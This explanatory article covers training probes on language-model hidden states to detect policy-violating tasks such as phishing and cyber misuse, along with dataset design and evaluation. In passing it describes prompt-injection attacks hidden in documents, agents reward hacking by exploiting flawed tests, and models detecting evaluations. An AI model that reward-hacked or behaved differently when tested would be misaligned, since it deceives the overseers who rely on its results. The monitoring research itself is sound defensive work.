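# Training Probes on Labelled Prompts to Recognise What Kind of Task a Language Model Is Performing

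## What a probe is and what it is asked to recognise

A probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input and estimates one property of that input. Researchers train probes on large language models to estimate, among other things, what kind of task a prompt sets, and in particular whether a written rule, called the policy, forbids that task. The probe learns from prompts labelled as violating, which ask for something the policy forbids, or compliant, which ask for something it allows.

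A policy that forbids help with fraud would rule out a request to draft a phishing email that poses as a bank and asks for the reader's password, but it would allow a request to write a training sheet that teaches office staff to spot such emails. The two prompts share a subject and much of their vocabulary, but a probe must score them differently to be useful for enforcing the policy.

### Who wants tasks recognised

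Companies that sell access to language models publish usage policies and need to detect when customers break them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including cyber operations and scams. One case was a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users.

Developers also train models to refuse such requests, but in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge current refusal training too fragile to rely on alone. They add monitoring, which uses separate systems to look for harmful requests while the model is in use. A second language model can do this by reading the conversation (a text monitor), but it may double the running cost if it is as capable as the model it monitors. A probe costs far less because it uses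 numbers the model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues work on requests for help with cyberattacks, where false alarms are hard to avoid because harmful requests closely resemble common, valuable requests from people defending their own systems. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) count refusing a legitimate request as a failure too, and observe that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders.

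Interest also comes from people who want international limits on AI research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 mechanisms governments could use to check that such limits hold. One is to run classifiers on the content of all inference (the use of trained models), including users' prompts and the models' tool use and outputs. AI companies already classify this content for prohibited uses, so Scher expects that adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy, but that proving to outside inspectors that the monitoring misses nothing would be very hard. Measuring the chips would be less intrusive, but probably could not show which task a model is performing. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a chip running a model that answers questions about sports will look very similar to one running the same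 model on questions about cybersecurity. Scher does not say what kind of classifier should read the content, or where the line between permitted and forbidden research should run. A probe is one candidate for the classifier, but it would need that line to be defined first.

### From a prompt to hidden states

Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a tokeniser cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has about 128,000 entries, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model then looks up a starting vector for each token. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which probe studies often use, this vector is a list of 4,096 numbers.

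The vectors pass through this model's 32 layers in sequence. Each layer computes an adjustment to every token's vector and adds it, so the vector leaving a layer includes the adjustments from all the layers up to that point. The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state. A prompt of 50 tokens therefore produces 1,600 hidden states, or about 6.5 million numbers, before the model starts writing its answer.

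Part of each layer's adjustment comes from attention, which in models of this kind brings in information only from the vectors of earlier tokens. In "Draft an email that poses as a bank", the hidden state at "email" cannot reflect the bank, because the bank comes later, while the state at the last token can reflect the whole sentence. This is why many probes use the end of the prompt. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) averages the hidden states of the last eight tokens. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues describe instead scores every token and averages the scores.

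### The basic probe

Call the chosen hidden state h. The basic probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The dot product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant offset. The sum w·h + b can be any number. The sigmoid maps it to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as an estimated probability that the prompt is violating. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe has 4,097 numbers, which are the 4,096 weights and b.

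Geometrically, w is a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the probe measures how far along that direction a hidden state lies. As Tsatsos points out, moving a hidden state any distance at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. Anything the model has computed about the prompt therefore affects the score only if it lies at least partly along w.

Training fits w and b to make the total cross-entropy loss small over prompts labelled 1 if violating and 0 if compliant. A violating prompt adds −log p to the loss, and a compliant one adds −log(1 − p). A violating prompt with p = 0.9 therefore adds 0.11, while one with p = 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. The language model's weights stay frozen, so it answers users exactly as it did before.

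*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing to work from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. The word "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted a linear classifier at each of many layers of image-recognition networks and compared these classifiers to thermometers placed at different points. In one network, ResNet-50, the probe's error rate fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% near the top. No layer can hold more information about the image than the image itself, so the error rate must fall because later layers represent that information in a form that a linear classifier can use. Similarly, a prompt's text already contains all the evidence about the requested task, so a probe is useful only if the model has done some of the work of interpreting that text. Hupkes,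 Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) called probes "diagnostic classifiers" in their study of how networks process nested arithmetic.

Belinkov also states the method's best-known limitation, which is that a probe can read a property from the hidden states even if the model does not use that property to produce its output. This matters less for a monitor than for a scientific explanation, because a flag can be correct either way, but it does matter to anyone who uses the flag to infer what the model is doing.

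Probing moved into safety research in 2023, when Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's hidden states to predict whether a statement was true. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) traces the work from there to probes for deception and for high-stakes conversations. It also reports that Levinstein and Herrmann found early on that truth probes failed even on negated sentences, which suggested that the probes had learned some other feature that correlated with truth in the training data. By 2026, Google had put probes for cyberattack requests into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

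### Measuring how well a probe does

Suppose a probe gives ten prompts the following scores. The prompts and the numbers are invented.

| Prompt | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Draft an email posing as a bank to collect passwords | violating | 0.95 |
| Write a text message posing as the tax office to get card numbers | violating | 0.85 |
| Write staff training on how to spot phishing emails | compliant | 0.75 |
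| Build a copy of a payroll login page that saves what people type | violating | 0.70 |
| Explain how spam filters catch phishing | compliant | 0.45 |
| Write a note from "IT" asking staff to confirm their logins at this address | violating | 0.40 |
| Remind staff to renew their passwords by Friday | compliant | 0.20 |
| Write a birthday invitation | compliant | 0.15 |
| Summarise these meeting notes | compliant | 0.10 |
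| Translate a soup recipe | compliant | 0.05 |

To act on the scores, an operator has to choose a threshold and flag every prompt that scores above it. At 0.5, the probe flags three of the four violating prompts, a recall of 75%, and one of the six compliant prompts, a false-positive rate of 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 flags the remaining violating prompt but also a second compliant one, raising the false-positive rate to 33%. At 0.8, the probe flags no compliant prompts, but recall falls to 50%.

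AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank the examples, without using a threshold. Bajwa and Poesio define it as the probability that a randomly chosen example with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Four violating and six compliant prompts make 24 pairs. The two top-scoring prompts outscore all six compliant ones, the payroll page outscores five, and the note from "IT" outscores four. That puts 21 pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of 21/24, or 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

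A threshold that works on one dataset can fail on another, even when the AUROC is good. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one test set, but the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of those in a second set, because the toxic prompts there received lower scores.

Even a low false-positive rate can overwhelm an operator with false flags, because violating prompts are rare. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's Claude models write a short safety assessment after each response. On one model, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%. If, hypothetically, one conversation in a thousand were harmful, those rates would produce 78 correct flags and 999 false ones in every 100,000 conversations.

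### The words, the request and what the model does

The two worst errors in the table are the high score for the legitimate staff training and the low score for the fraudulent note from "IT". Both probably occur because the probe responds mainly to words such as "phishing". Such a probe can still do reasonably well on a test set in which most violating prompts use alarming words.

Real probes rely partly on vocabulary. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and tested them on benign prompts that merely sound harmful. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts (35% for Llama-3.1-8B), but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They had also learned more than vocabulary. On a test set whose safe prompts contain alarming words by design ("How can I kill a Python process?"), the probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier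 that used only the text.

Even a probe that does not rely on vocabulary may be tracking either the task the user requests or the task the model performs. These differ whenever the model refuses. If the user asks for a phishing email and the model declines, the requested task is fraud, but the task the model performs is writing a refusal. A label attached to the prompt describes the request, regardless of how the model responds.

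Hidden states carry information about both whether an instruction is harmful and whether the model will refuse it, but at different places in the prompt. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole input, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. Harmful instructions that the model accepted tended to lie near other harmful instructions at the first position, but nearer to accepted harmless instructions at the second. A probe trained on the same prompts can therefore pick up a different property if it reads the hidden state a few tokens later.

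Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) found the same distinction in *Get my drift?*, which studies prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document the model reads. They compared the model's hidden states before and after it read the document, and the difference revealed the extra instruction. The signal was about as large whether or not the model then followed the instruction. Their detector therefore recognises a task that the model has represented from its input, and a flag is not evidence that the attack worked.

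A probe for the task the model performs needs different labels. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) had seven reasoning models answer prompts and used another model to judge whether each final response was harmful. They then trained probes to predict that judgement from the hidden states of the prompt and of the reasoning that preceded the response. The best of these probes reached an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.97, depending on the model. Probes trained on the labels of existing datasets often came close. Harmful responses mostly follow harmful requests, so a probe for one will do fairly well as a probe for the other.

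How often the requested task differs from the performed task depends on the model. Oathout and colleagues gave 1,849 cyber misuse prompts to a range of models. The leading open-weight model produced a violation 44% of the time, and the two best closed models did so less than 1% of the time. On those two closed models, a perfect probe for the performed task would flag almost nothing, while a perfect probe for the requested task would flag every attempt. A company that wants to find the customers behind the attempts therefore needs a probe for the requested task. Zhang and colleagues' assessments record whether a request was potentially harmful separately from whether Claude refused it.

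Another design choice is how finely to divide the tasks. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes GAVEL, a research project that replaces broad labels such as "cybercrime" with small elements such as "create content" and "personal information", each recognised from the model's activations. Logical rules then combine the elements to detect a specific threat such as phishing. People can read and edit the rule that defines a forbidden task, whereas the basic probe's definition is contained in the 4,096 weights of w and can be specified only through the choice of labelled prompts.

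## Evidence that hidden states encode the task

A probe can recognise a task only if prompts that set the same task produce hidden states with something in common that doesn't come from shared wording. The clearest evidence that they do comes from tasks far simpler than fraud, such as giving the opposite of a word. Researchers can set such a task through examples, without naming it, and check the answers automatically.

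### Moving a task from one prompt to another

The prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" doesn't state that the answer should be an antonym. The model has to infer this from the examples, an ability known as in-context learning. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, on a set of antonym prompts and averaged the last token's hidden states at layer 12. When they gave the model new words without examples and added this average to its hidden state at the same layer, it produced the antonym 24.3% of the time.

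Averaging hidden states over many prompts reduces the influence of each prompt's wording and keeps what the prompts share, including their format and task. Format alone is unlikely to make a model produce antonyms, so the average must carry some information about the task. The effect was weak, however. Across six tasks, including translating into French and naming a country's capital, adding these averages raised accuracy from 5.5% to 9.5%.

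Todd and colleagues got a much stronger effect by finding the attention heads that carry information about the task. Each layer of GPT-J has 16 heads, and each head brings in its own information from earlier tokens. The researchers averaged each head's output over the prompts for a task. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, so that the examples no longer showed any task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts. They measured a head's influence by how much this replacement raised the probability of the correct answer. They added up the average outputs of the ten most influential heads to get what they called the task's function vector.

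Function vectors raised accuracy on the six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences very unlike the original prompts. Adding the vectors in late layers had far less effect, which suggests that they specify a task for later layers to carry out.

The difference-of-means probe, a common kind of probe, uses the same sort of average. Its direction is the average hidden state of the violating prompts minus that of the compliant ones.

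A single vector does not capture every task. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that a task vector, extracted from the model's hidden states, acts like one worked example that blends all the examples in the prompt. They predicted that task vectors would fail on certain one-to-one mappings that a model cannot learn from one example, and confirmed this in practical language models.

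The vector also depends on how the prompt specifies the task. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from written instructions as well as from examples. They compared the 20 most influential heads for each form of prompt and found only 4 heads in both lists for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, and 7 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models. They conclude that it will be hard to monitor which task a model has inferred across all forms of prompt. For instance, a probe trained only on written requests might miss the task when a user pastes in three phishing emails and leaves room for a fourth.

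### Task decodability and performance

Function vectors work better for some tasks than for others. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trace the difference to how clearly a model separates the tasks internally. They used two families of tasks, each with inputs that look alike from task to task. In the first family, each example pairs a sentence with a word from it, and the hidden rule is to pick the first noun, the first verb or the first word of another part of speech. In the second, each example combines two binary numbers using a hidden logical operation, such as AND or XOR.

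Task decodability is the share of prompts whose task can be predicted correctly from similar hidden states. The hidden states are taken just before the answer, for 100 prompts per task, and the predicted task for each prompt is the most common one among the ten nearest hidden states from all the other prompts. Guessing would score below 0.2. Llama-3.1-8B was generally more accurate on tasks with higher decodability, and the same held for Llama-3.1-70B and three Gemma 2 models.

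Han and colleagues also replaced a layer's output with the average for the correct task. This raised accuracy by up to about 14% on tasks with well-separated hidden states, such as picking nouns, but by only about 2% on tasks whose hidden states overlapped. They then tried three ways to improve performance: retraining the model's first ten layers, retraining its last ten, and giving it a more helpful prompt.

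| Llama-3.1-8B | Parts of speech: decodability | Parts of speech: accuracy | Binary logic: decodability | Binary logic: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First ten layers retrained | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last ten layers retrained | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| More helpful prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Retraining the early layers raised both decodability and accuracy, which fits the view of Han and colleagues that early layers identify the task and later layers carry it out. The other rows show that the two measures do not always go together. With the more helpful prompt, the part of speech was almost perfectly decodable, yet the model still picked the wrong word about two-thirds of the time. Retraining the last layers more than doubled accuracy on binary logic without changing decodability. A task probe can therefore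 score highly on a model that recognises the task but does it badly.

### How transformers store a task's identity

Two papers from 2026 examine small transformers trained from scratch on artificial tasks, where the researchers know exactly which tasks the network has seen. In Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, one such task is predicting the rolls of a biased die. Each sequence comes from one of several dice, and the network has to work out which one from the rolls so far. The hidden state at a given position is approximately

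h ≈ μ + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + … + β_Kθ_K + ν.

Here μ is the average hidden state over all K dice, and ν depends only on the latest roll. The task vector θₖ is the average hidden state for die k after a long sequence, minus μ. The weights β are at least 0 and add up to 1. With three dice, they start near one third each and shift towards the correct die as rolls accumulate, closely tracking the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. When Yan and colleagues replaced β with random weights, the network's predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of dice, so the network uses this part of the hidden state.

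If prompts to a large model have the same structure, a linear probe's score splits into parts as well. Taking the dot product of w with each term gives

w·h ≈ w·μ + β₁(w·θ₁) + … + β_K(w·θ_K) + w·ν.

The score then rises as the model assigns a higher probability to the task being forbidden, but the latest token can also raise or lower it through the last term, regardless of the task.

The formula covers only tasks from training. Networks that had trained on enough different dice could also predict new ones, and the hidden states for these lay almost at right angles to all the task vectors. Removing the task-vector part of the hidden state eliminated all of the network's gain from context on its main training dice, but only 12% of its gain on new dice. Removing a different, nearly perpendicular part eliminated 4% and 96% of these gains, respectively.

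Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained language models, using word tasks from Todd and colleagues and unnatural variants of them. As examples accumulated, hidden states for the familiar tasks moved towards the matching task vector, while those for the variants stayed nearly perpendicular to the task vectors. The language-model results are observational, because Yan and colleagues intervened only in the small networks. They still suggest that a probe trained on known prohibited tasks could miss an unfamiliar one if that task moves hidden states only at right angles to the probe's direction, w. However, Yan and colleagues did not test prohibited tasks, and an unfamiliar kind of fraud may resemble known fraud more than the variants resemble ordinary word tasks.

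Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the computation in a two-layer transformer trained on sequences from a fixed set of random processes, where each symbol depends only on the one before it. In one mode, the first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols, and the second averages these codes into a task vector, which the network combines with the current symbol to predict the next. When they inserted the task vector from a sequence of process B while the network was processing a sequence from A, the network predicted by B's rule.

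The same network can also work without a task vector. When the training set contained more than about 94 processes, the network first learned to look up what had followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence. This method works on any process without identifying which one is running. Gibson and colleagues estimate that with more than about 7,000 processes, the network would keep using it indefinitely. Good performance on a task therefore does not guarantee that the network has identified the task in a way a probe could detect.

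### Decodable information and used information

The experiments above changed hidden states and observed the effect on the model's behaviour. Most probe studies only measure how well a probe predicts labels, so they cannot rule out Belinkov's worry that the model does not use the property. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this in the language model BERT by removing a property, such as part of speech, from the hidden states and measuring the effect on word prediction. How well a probe could predict a property did not correlate with how much removing it affected word prediction.

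*The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) reports a similar gap for system prompts, which are instructions that a developer places before the user's messages. Usama and Chang wrote 20 system prompts in five categories: minimal instructions, personas, safety rules, output formats and subject areas. They paired each with 100 queries and ran the pairs through 17 models. In 14 of these models, a five-way classifier identified the category from the change that the system prompt caused in the hidden states. Its accuracy averaged 97.8%, compared with 21% by chance, and exceeded 85% at every layer.

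The geometry of the hidden states changed much less uniformly. For each layer, Usama and Chang compared the pattern of similarities among a query's hidden states with and without the system prompt. Identical patterns scored 1, and a layer counted as changed if it scored below 0.95. Across the 14 models, persona prompts changed 50% of layers on average. Safety prompts changed 7%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 5% for minimal prompts. Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without deeply acting on them.

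The classifier's 1,900 samples came from only 19 system prompts. Unless all samples from each prompt were kept in the same fold, the classifier was trained on every prompt it was tested on, and could score well by recognising those 19 texts rather than safety instructions in general. Usama and Chang prove that the geometric measure responds weakly to small changes, so it could miss the change behind refusal, which may lie along a single direction. Their causal test does support the measure in general. Restoring the original hidden states at the five most changed layers altered the output more than restoring them at the five least changed layers in 16 of the 17 models. But the test measured how much of the output looked like code, so it does not show that safety instructions go unused.

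A probe's direction can mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analysed a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe's direction, and separately by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

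The researchers then deleted features while the model answered. Deleting those that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. The gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested on the other. So the probe picked up something the model uses, along with much that has little influence on its answers.

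*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear method could often recover a concept's broader category from the hidden states of all four models it examined. But in one of them, Qwen3 14B, changing the hidden states along the same directions only weakly controlled the words the model predicted.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tracked the gap between what probes can detect and what affects the model's answers during training, using saved versions of six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The prompts were controlled contrasts between answer formats. After 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, probes already reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every model size. Xun then pushed the hidden states along each probe's direction and compared the effect on the model's answers with that of equally long pushes in random directions.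 The effects did not detectably differ in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training step. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, the push along the probe's direction made the correct answer less likely.

These results show that a direction that is good for reading a property can be useless for changing behaviour, though the models might still use the property through other directions. The probes behind the early AUROC were probably detecting something simple in the text, because after 1,000 steps the largest model's own answers were barely better than chance. Measurement noise was eight times greater for the largest model than for the smallest, and Xun rates a replication on two OLMo-2 models as weak.

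The causal evidence is more encouraging for harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal. Pushing hidden states along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing that judgement. Fine-tuning the models to accept harmful instructions also left the harmfulness signal largely intact. This is evidence for a general judgement of harm, which is coarser than recognising a particular task, but there may be finer structure beneath it. The forum post *harmfulness directions in olmo* computed a separate direction for each subcategory of harm in Olmo 3 7B and found that they did not converge on one direction, although they shared a structured space.

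### An activity the prompt does not state

In all these experiments, the prompt determines the task through a request, examples or a system prompt. But a model can also do something nobody asked for, such as reward hacking, where it gets a high score without doing what its developers intended. For example, a model asked to write code might exploit a flaw in the tests that grade it. The prompt asks only for working code, so a probe cannot detect the cheating from the request.

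Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking. The company examined three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents, and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Its definition was broad and counted recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and copying memorised solutions. Goodfire built the probes from the difference between average hidden states on simple synthetic code examples. It reports that they generalised well beyond those examples and caught cases that a language model reading the agent's reasoning had missed. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

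To check what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for the internet text that activates it most strongly. One passage was about computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests, and another was about an image-translation program that hid information it would need later. These examples suggest that the direction represents gaming a measure in general, rather than details of the synthetic code. They also show that the direction activates when a model only reads about cheating, so an agent summarising an article on exam fraud might activate it.

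An operator can still use such a probe as an alarm, because an alarm only needs a correlation that holds for the inputs it will receive. Xun also endorses probes as sensors but warns against assuming that they can control a model.

A probe score alone shows only that the hidden state resembles those of the training examples with that label. Claiming that a model is cheating or committing fraud requires other evidence, which can come from its behaviour or from interventions. For example, the agent's log may show that it copied the answer key, or the finished email may be written as if it came from a bank. An intervention provides evidence if inserting the task's representation makes the model perform the task, as with antonyms in GPT-J, or if removing it makes the model stop.

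## Building the labelled set of compliant and violating prompts

A probe learns the policy only from labelled prompts, so anything that separates the two classes in the training set can shape its direction, w, even if the policy doesn't mention it. The labels therefore have to follow the policy, and features of the prompts that are irrelevant to the policy must not help predict the label.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) describes a large-scale example of this, the Iris Cyber Probe, which Reflection AI built to detect cyber misuse of its language model Beam. Beam can work as an agent, running programs and using other tools over many steps, so the probe's training examples are pieces of long conversations rather than single prompts.

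### Turning the policy into questions

Broad categories make poor labels. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a detector trained on a hate-speech dataset that flags harmless discussions of ethnic cultures. Its more precise rule for phishing applies when the model is creating content and that content directs someone to click something, grant access or give personal information. Two people who disagree about whether a prompt counts as phishing may still agree on each of these points.

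As written, the rule also covers a real bank's email asking customers to click a link and update their address. A policy against fraud needs a further condition, so a labeller might work through three questions:

1. Does the prompt ask for a message or page addressed to other people?
2. Would that text get its readers to click a link, grant access or give personal information?
3. Would it misrepresent who is asking, or why?

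A prompt is violating if all three answers are yes, and compliant otherwise. The policy also has to settle foreseeable disputes. For example, a fake phishing email for a staff drill meets all three conditions, so the policy must state whether drills are exempt. Under Reflection AI's cyber policy, calling something an exercise does not automatically excuse it. Alfano and colleagues also gave a version of this policy with 42 detailed questions to the text monitors they compared with their probe. Each question comes with examples of what it includes and excludes.

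Rozenfeld and colleagues build a separate training set for each element of a rule. The set for "making a threat", for instance, contains hundreds of threatening sentences. They instruct the model to revise each sentence while thinking about making threats, then train a detector on the activations from the revision. A new rule built from the same elements therefore needs no new examples. However, the instruction names the element, so the detector may partly learn what activations look like after the model has read that name.

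### Finding violating and compliant examples

The Iris training set contains 52,387 conversations. About 53% are deployment data, 33% come from automated red teaming, and 14% come from two vendors, Gray Swan and Handshake. In automated red teaming, one language model plays a user with a given objective and another responds, which produces realistic conversations in large numbers. Some of these conversations take place in a real computing environment, and in others a language model simulates the results of the agent's commands.

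Alfano and colleagues covered the field by drawing techniques from two public catalogues of hacking methods, MITRE ATT&CK and HackTricks. Whether an objective is harmful depends on the class of technique it uses.

| Class of technique | Examples | When the objective is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive | Developing patches | Never |
| Dual-use | Penetration testing, network scanning | Only if the purpose is offensive or malicious |
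| Offensive | Deploying worms, stealing credentials | Always |

For defensive and offensive techniques, the subject alone predicts whether the objective is harmful. A probe could learn to associate worms with harm and patches with safety without picking up on what the user wants to do. Only the dual-use techniques appear with both harmful and harmless objectives, so they matter most for training the probe to distinguish between the two.

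Compliant examples should include plenty of ordinary traffic, because that will make up most of a deployed probe's input. They should also include hard negatives, which are compliant prompts that resemble violating ones. If the only compliant prompts were recipes and meeting notes, a phishing probe would learn to flag any mention of passwords.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, measured how much hard negatives help. Their probes were meant to detect when an agent had just read text containing an attacker's instructions. The negative examples in the usual training data come from other moments in the same attacked conversations. The attacks therefore also differ from the negatives in timing, length and formatting, so a probe can use any of these as a surface cue.

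Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of negative example. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the attacker's text. A look-alike keeps the formatting of the attack but contains a harmless notice. The table gives the median share, over six open models, of harmless cases that the probes flagged at a threshold of 0.5. The last column covers ordinary instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. None of the probes had trained on these instructions.

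| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Ordinary instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual data | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| With both | 16% | 9% | 26% |

Clean twins mainly removed the timing cue and look-alikes mainly removed the formatting cue, so neither replaced the other. There were only about 450 to 580 examples of each kind per model, compared with at least 12,000 of the usual negatives. Resemblance to the attacks mattered more than quantity. Adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversations only reduced false alarms on twins to 45%.

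The added look-alikes all used one attack format, and the improvement carried over only partly to other formats. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other formats, which the probe had seen only in attacks, it still flagged 49% of them, down from 92% with the usual data. Hard negatives can also reduce recall. In applications absent from the training data, the probe flagged 58% of plainly worded attacks, down from 89%.

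### Matched pairs

An attack prompt and its clean counterpart form a matched pair. For single prompts, a language model can produce such pairs by rewriting. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) pairs about 500 harmful prompts with benign rewrites. Because the two prompts in a pair share many surface cues, a probe can't use those cues to tell them apart, even the ones nobody thought to list.

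A probe learns whatever differs within the pairs, which may not be the intended distinction. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) wanted a probe for whether a model is being tested. In one of their pairs, both prompts ask the model whether it is aware of undergoing an evaluation, and they differ only in whether the model answers "(A)", meaning yes, or "(B)", meaning no. They balanced the two letters across their training data, so the letter alone does not reveal the label. But this pair contrasts admitting to being in a test with denying it, which is not quite the same as the contrast between being in a test and being in real use.

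The same problem arises if every compliant prompt is a violating one with "never" or "how to spot" added, because a probe could then learn to recognise those phrases. The changes within pairs should therefore vary, which can be done by basing them on different policy questions. The invented prompts below are a small example set for phishing, in which each compliant prompt fails a different question.

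| Format | Violating | Compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | Write an email that passes as one from the chess club and asks members to enter their card number at my link to pay this year's fee. | Write an email from our chess club that asks members to enter their card number at our link to pay this year's fee. |
| Role-play | Play Dana, a con artist who poses as the helpdesk. Write the email that gets staff to send Dana their passwords. | Play Dana, a con artist who now trains staff. Write the email that gets staff to report anyone who asks for their passwords. |
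| Long document | [A staff handbook of 3,000 words.] Using the names above, write a message from the finance director that gets staff to enter their bank details on my page. | [The same handbook.] Using the names above, tell me who may approve changes to staff bank details. |

The chess club's real email asks for card numbers but does not misrepresent who is asking, so the answer to the third question is no. The reformed con artist's email does not ask readers for anything private, so the answer to the second is no. The prompt asking about the handbook does not request a message to anyone else, so the answer to the first is no. A full set would include all three kinds of compliant prompt in every format.

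### When the format predicts the label

Suppose the builder writes 200 scenarios like these, each in all three formats with both labels. That makes 1,200 prompts, half violating and half compliant. This is a crossed design, because each format appears equally often with each label, so knowing that a prompt is a role-play doesn't help predict whether it is violating.

Suppose the builder takes 600 violating prompts from a collection of role-plays and 600 compliant ones from ordinary requests and documents. A probe that responds only to role-play would classify every prompt correctly. Its cross-entropy loss would be close to zero, so training would not push it to detect phishing. Holding back some of the prompts for testing would not expose the problem, because they would follow the same pattern.

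The crossed set would expose this flaw, because the probe would flag all 400 role-plays (200 violating and 200 compliant) and nothing else. Its recall and false-positive rate would both be 33%, and its AUROC would be 0.5. In use, it would flag novelists who asked for role-play and miss anyone who asked directly for a phishing email.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports a similar failure in a probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell test questions from real users' requests. As is usual in such work, the test questions came in rigid formats such as multiple choice, and the users' requests were free-form. When a language model rewrote the users' requests as benchmark questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. It classified none of the free-form test prompts as tests. Rewriting the users' requests in an academic tone without changing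 their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formality.

Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of format and purpose. The probe classified only 7.2% of the reformatted requests as tests and recognised all the free-form test prompts. This is good evidence that training on all four combinations stops a probe from relying on format alone, but weaker evidence that the probe learned the purpose, because the free-form test prompts all came from one dialogue dataset, which the probe could have learned to recognise instead.

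Probes can also fail on role-play when the training set leaves it out. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a standard truth probe performed close to chance when models played characters who hold false beliefs. Reading a different token and adding chat formatting both helped, but the most robust probe was also trained on "forced-opposite" questions.

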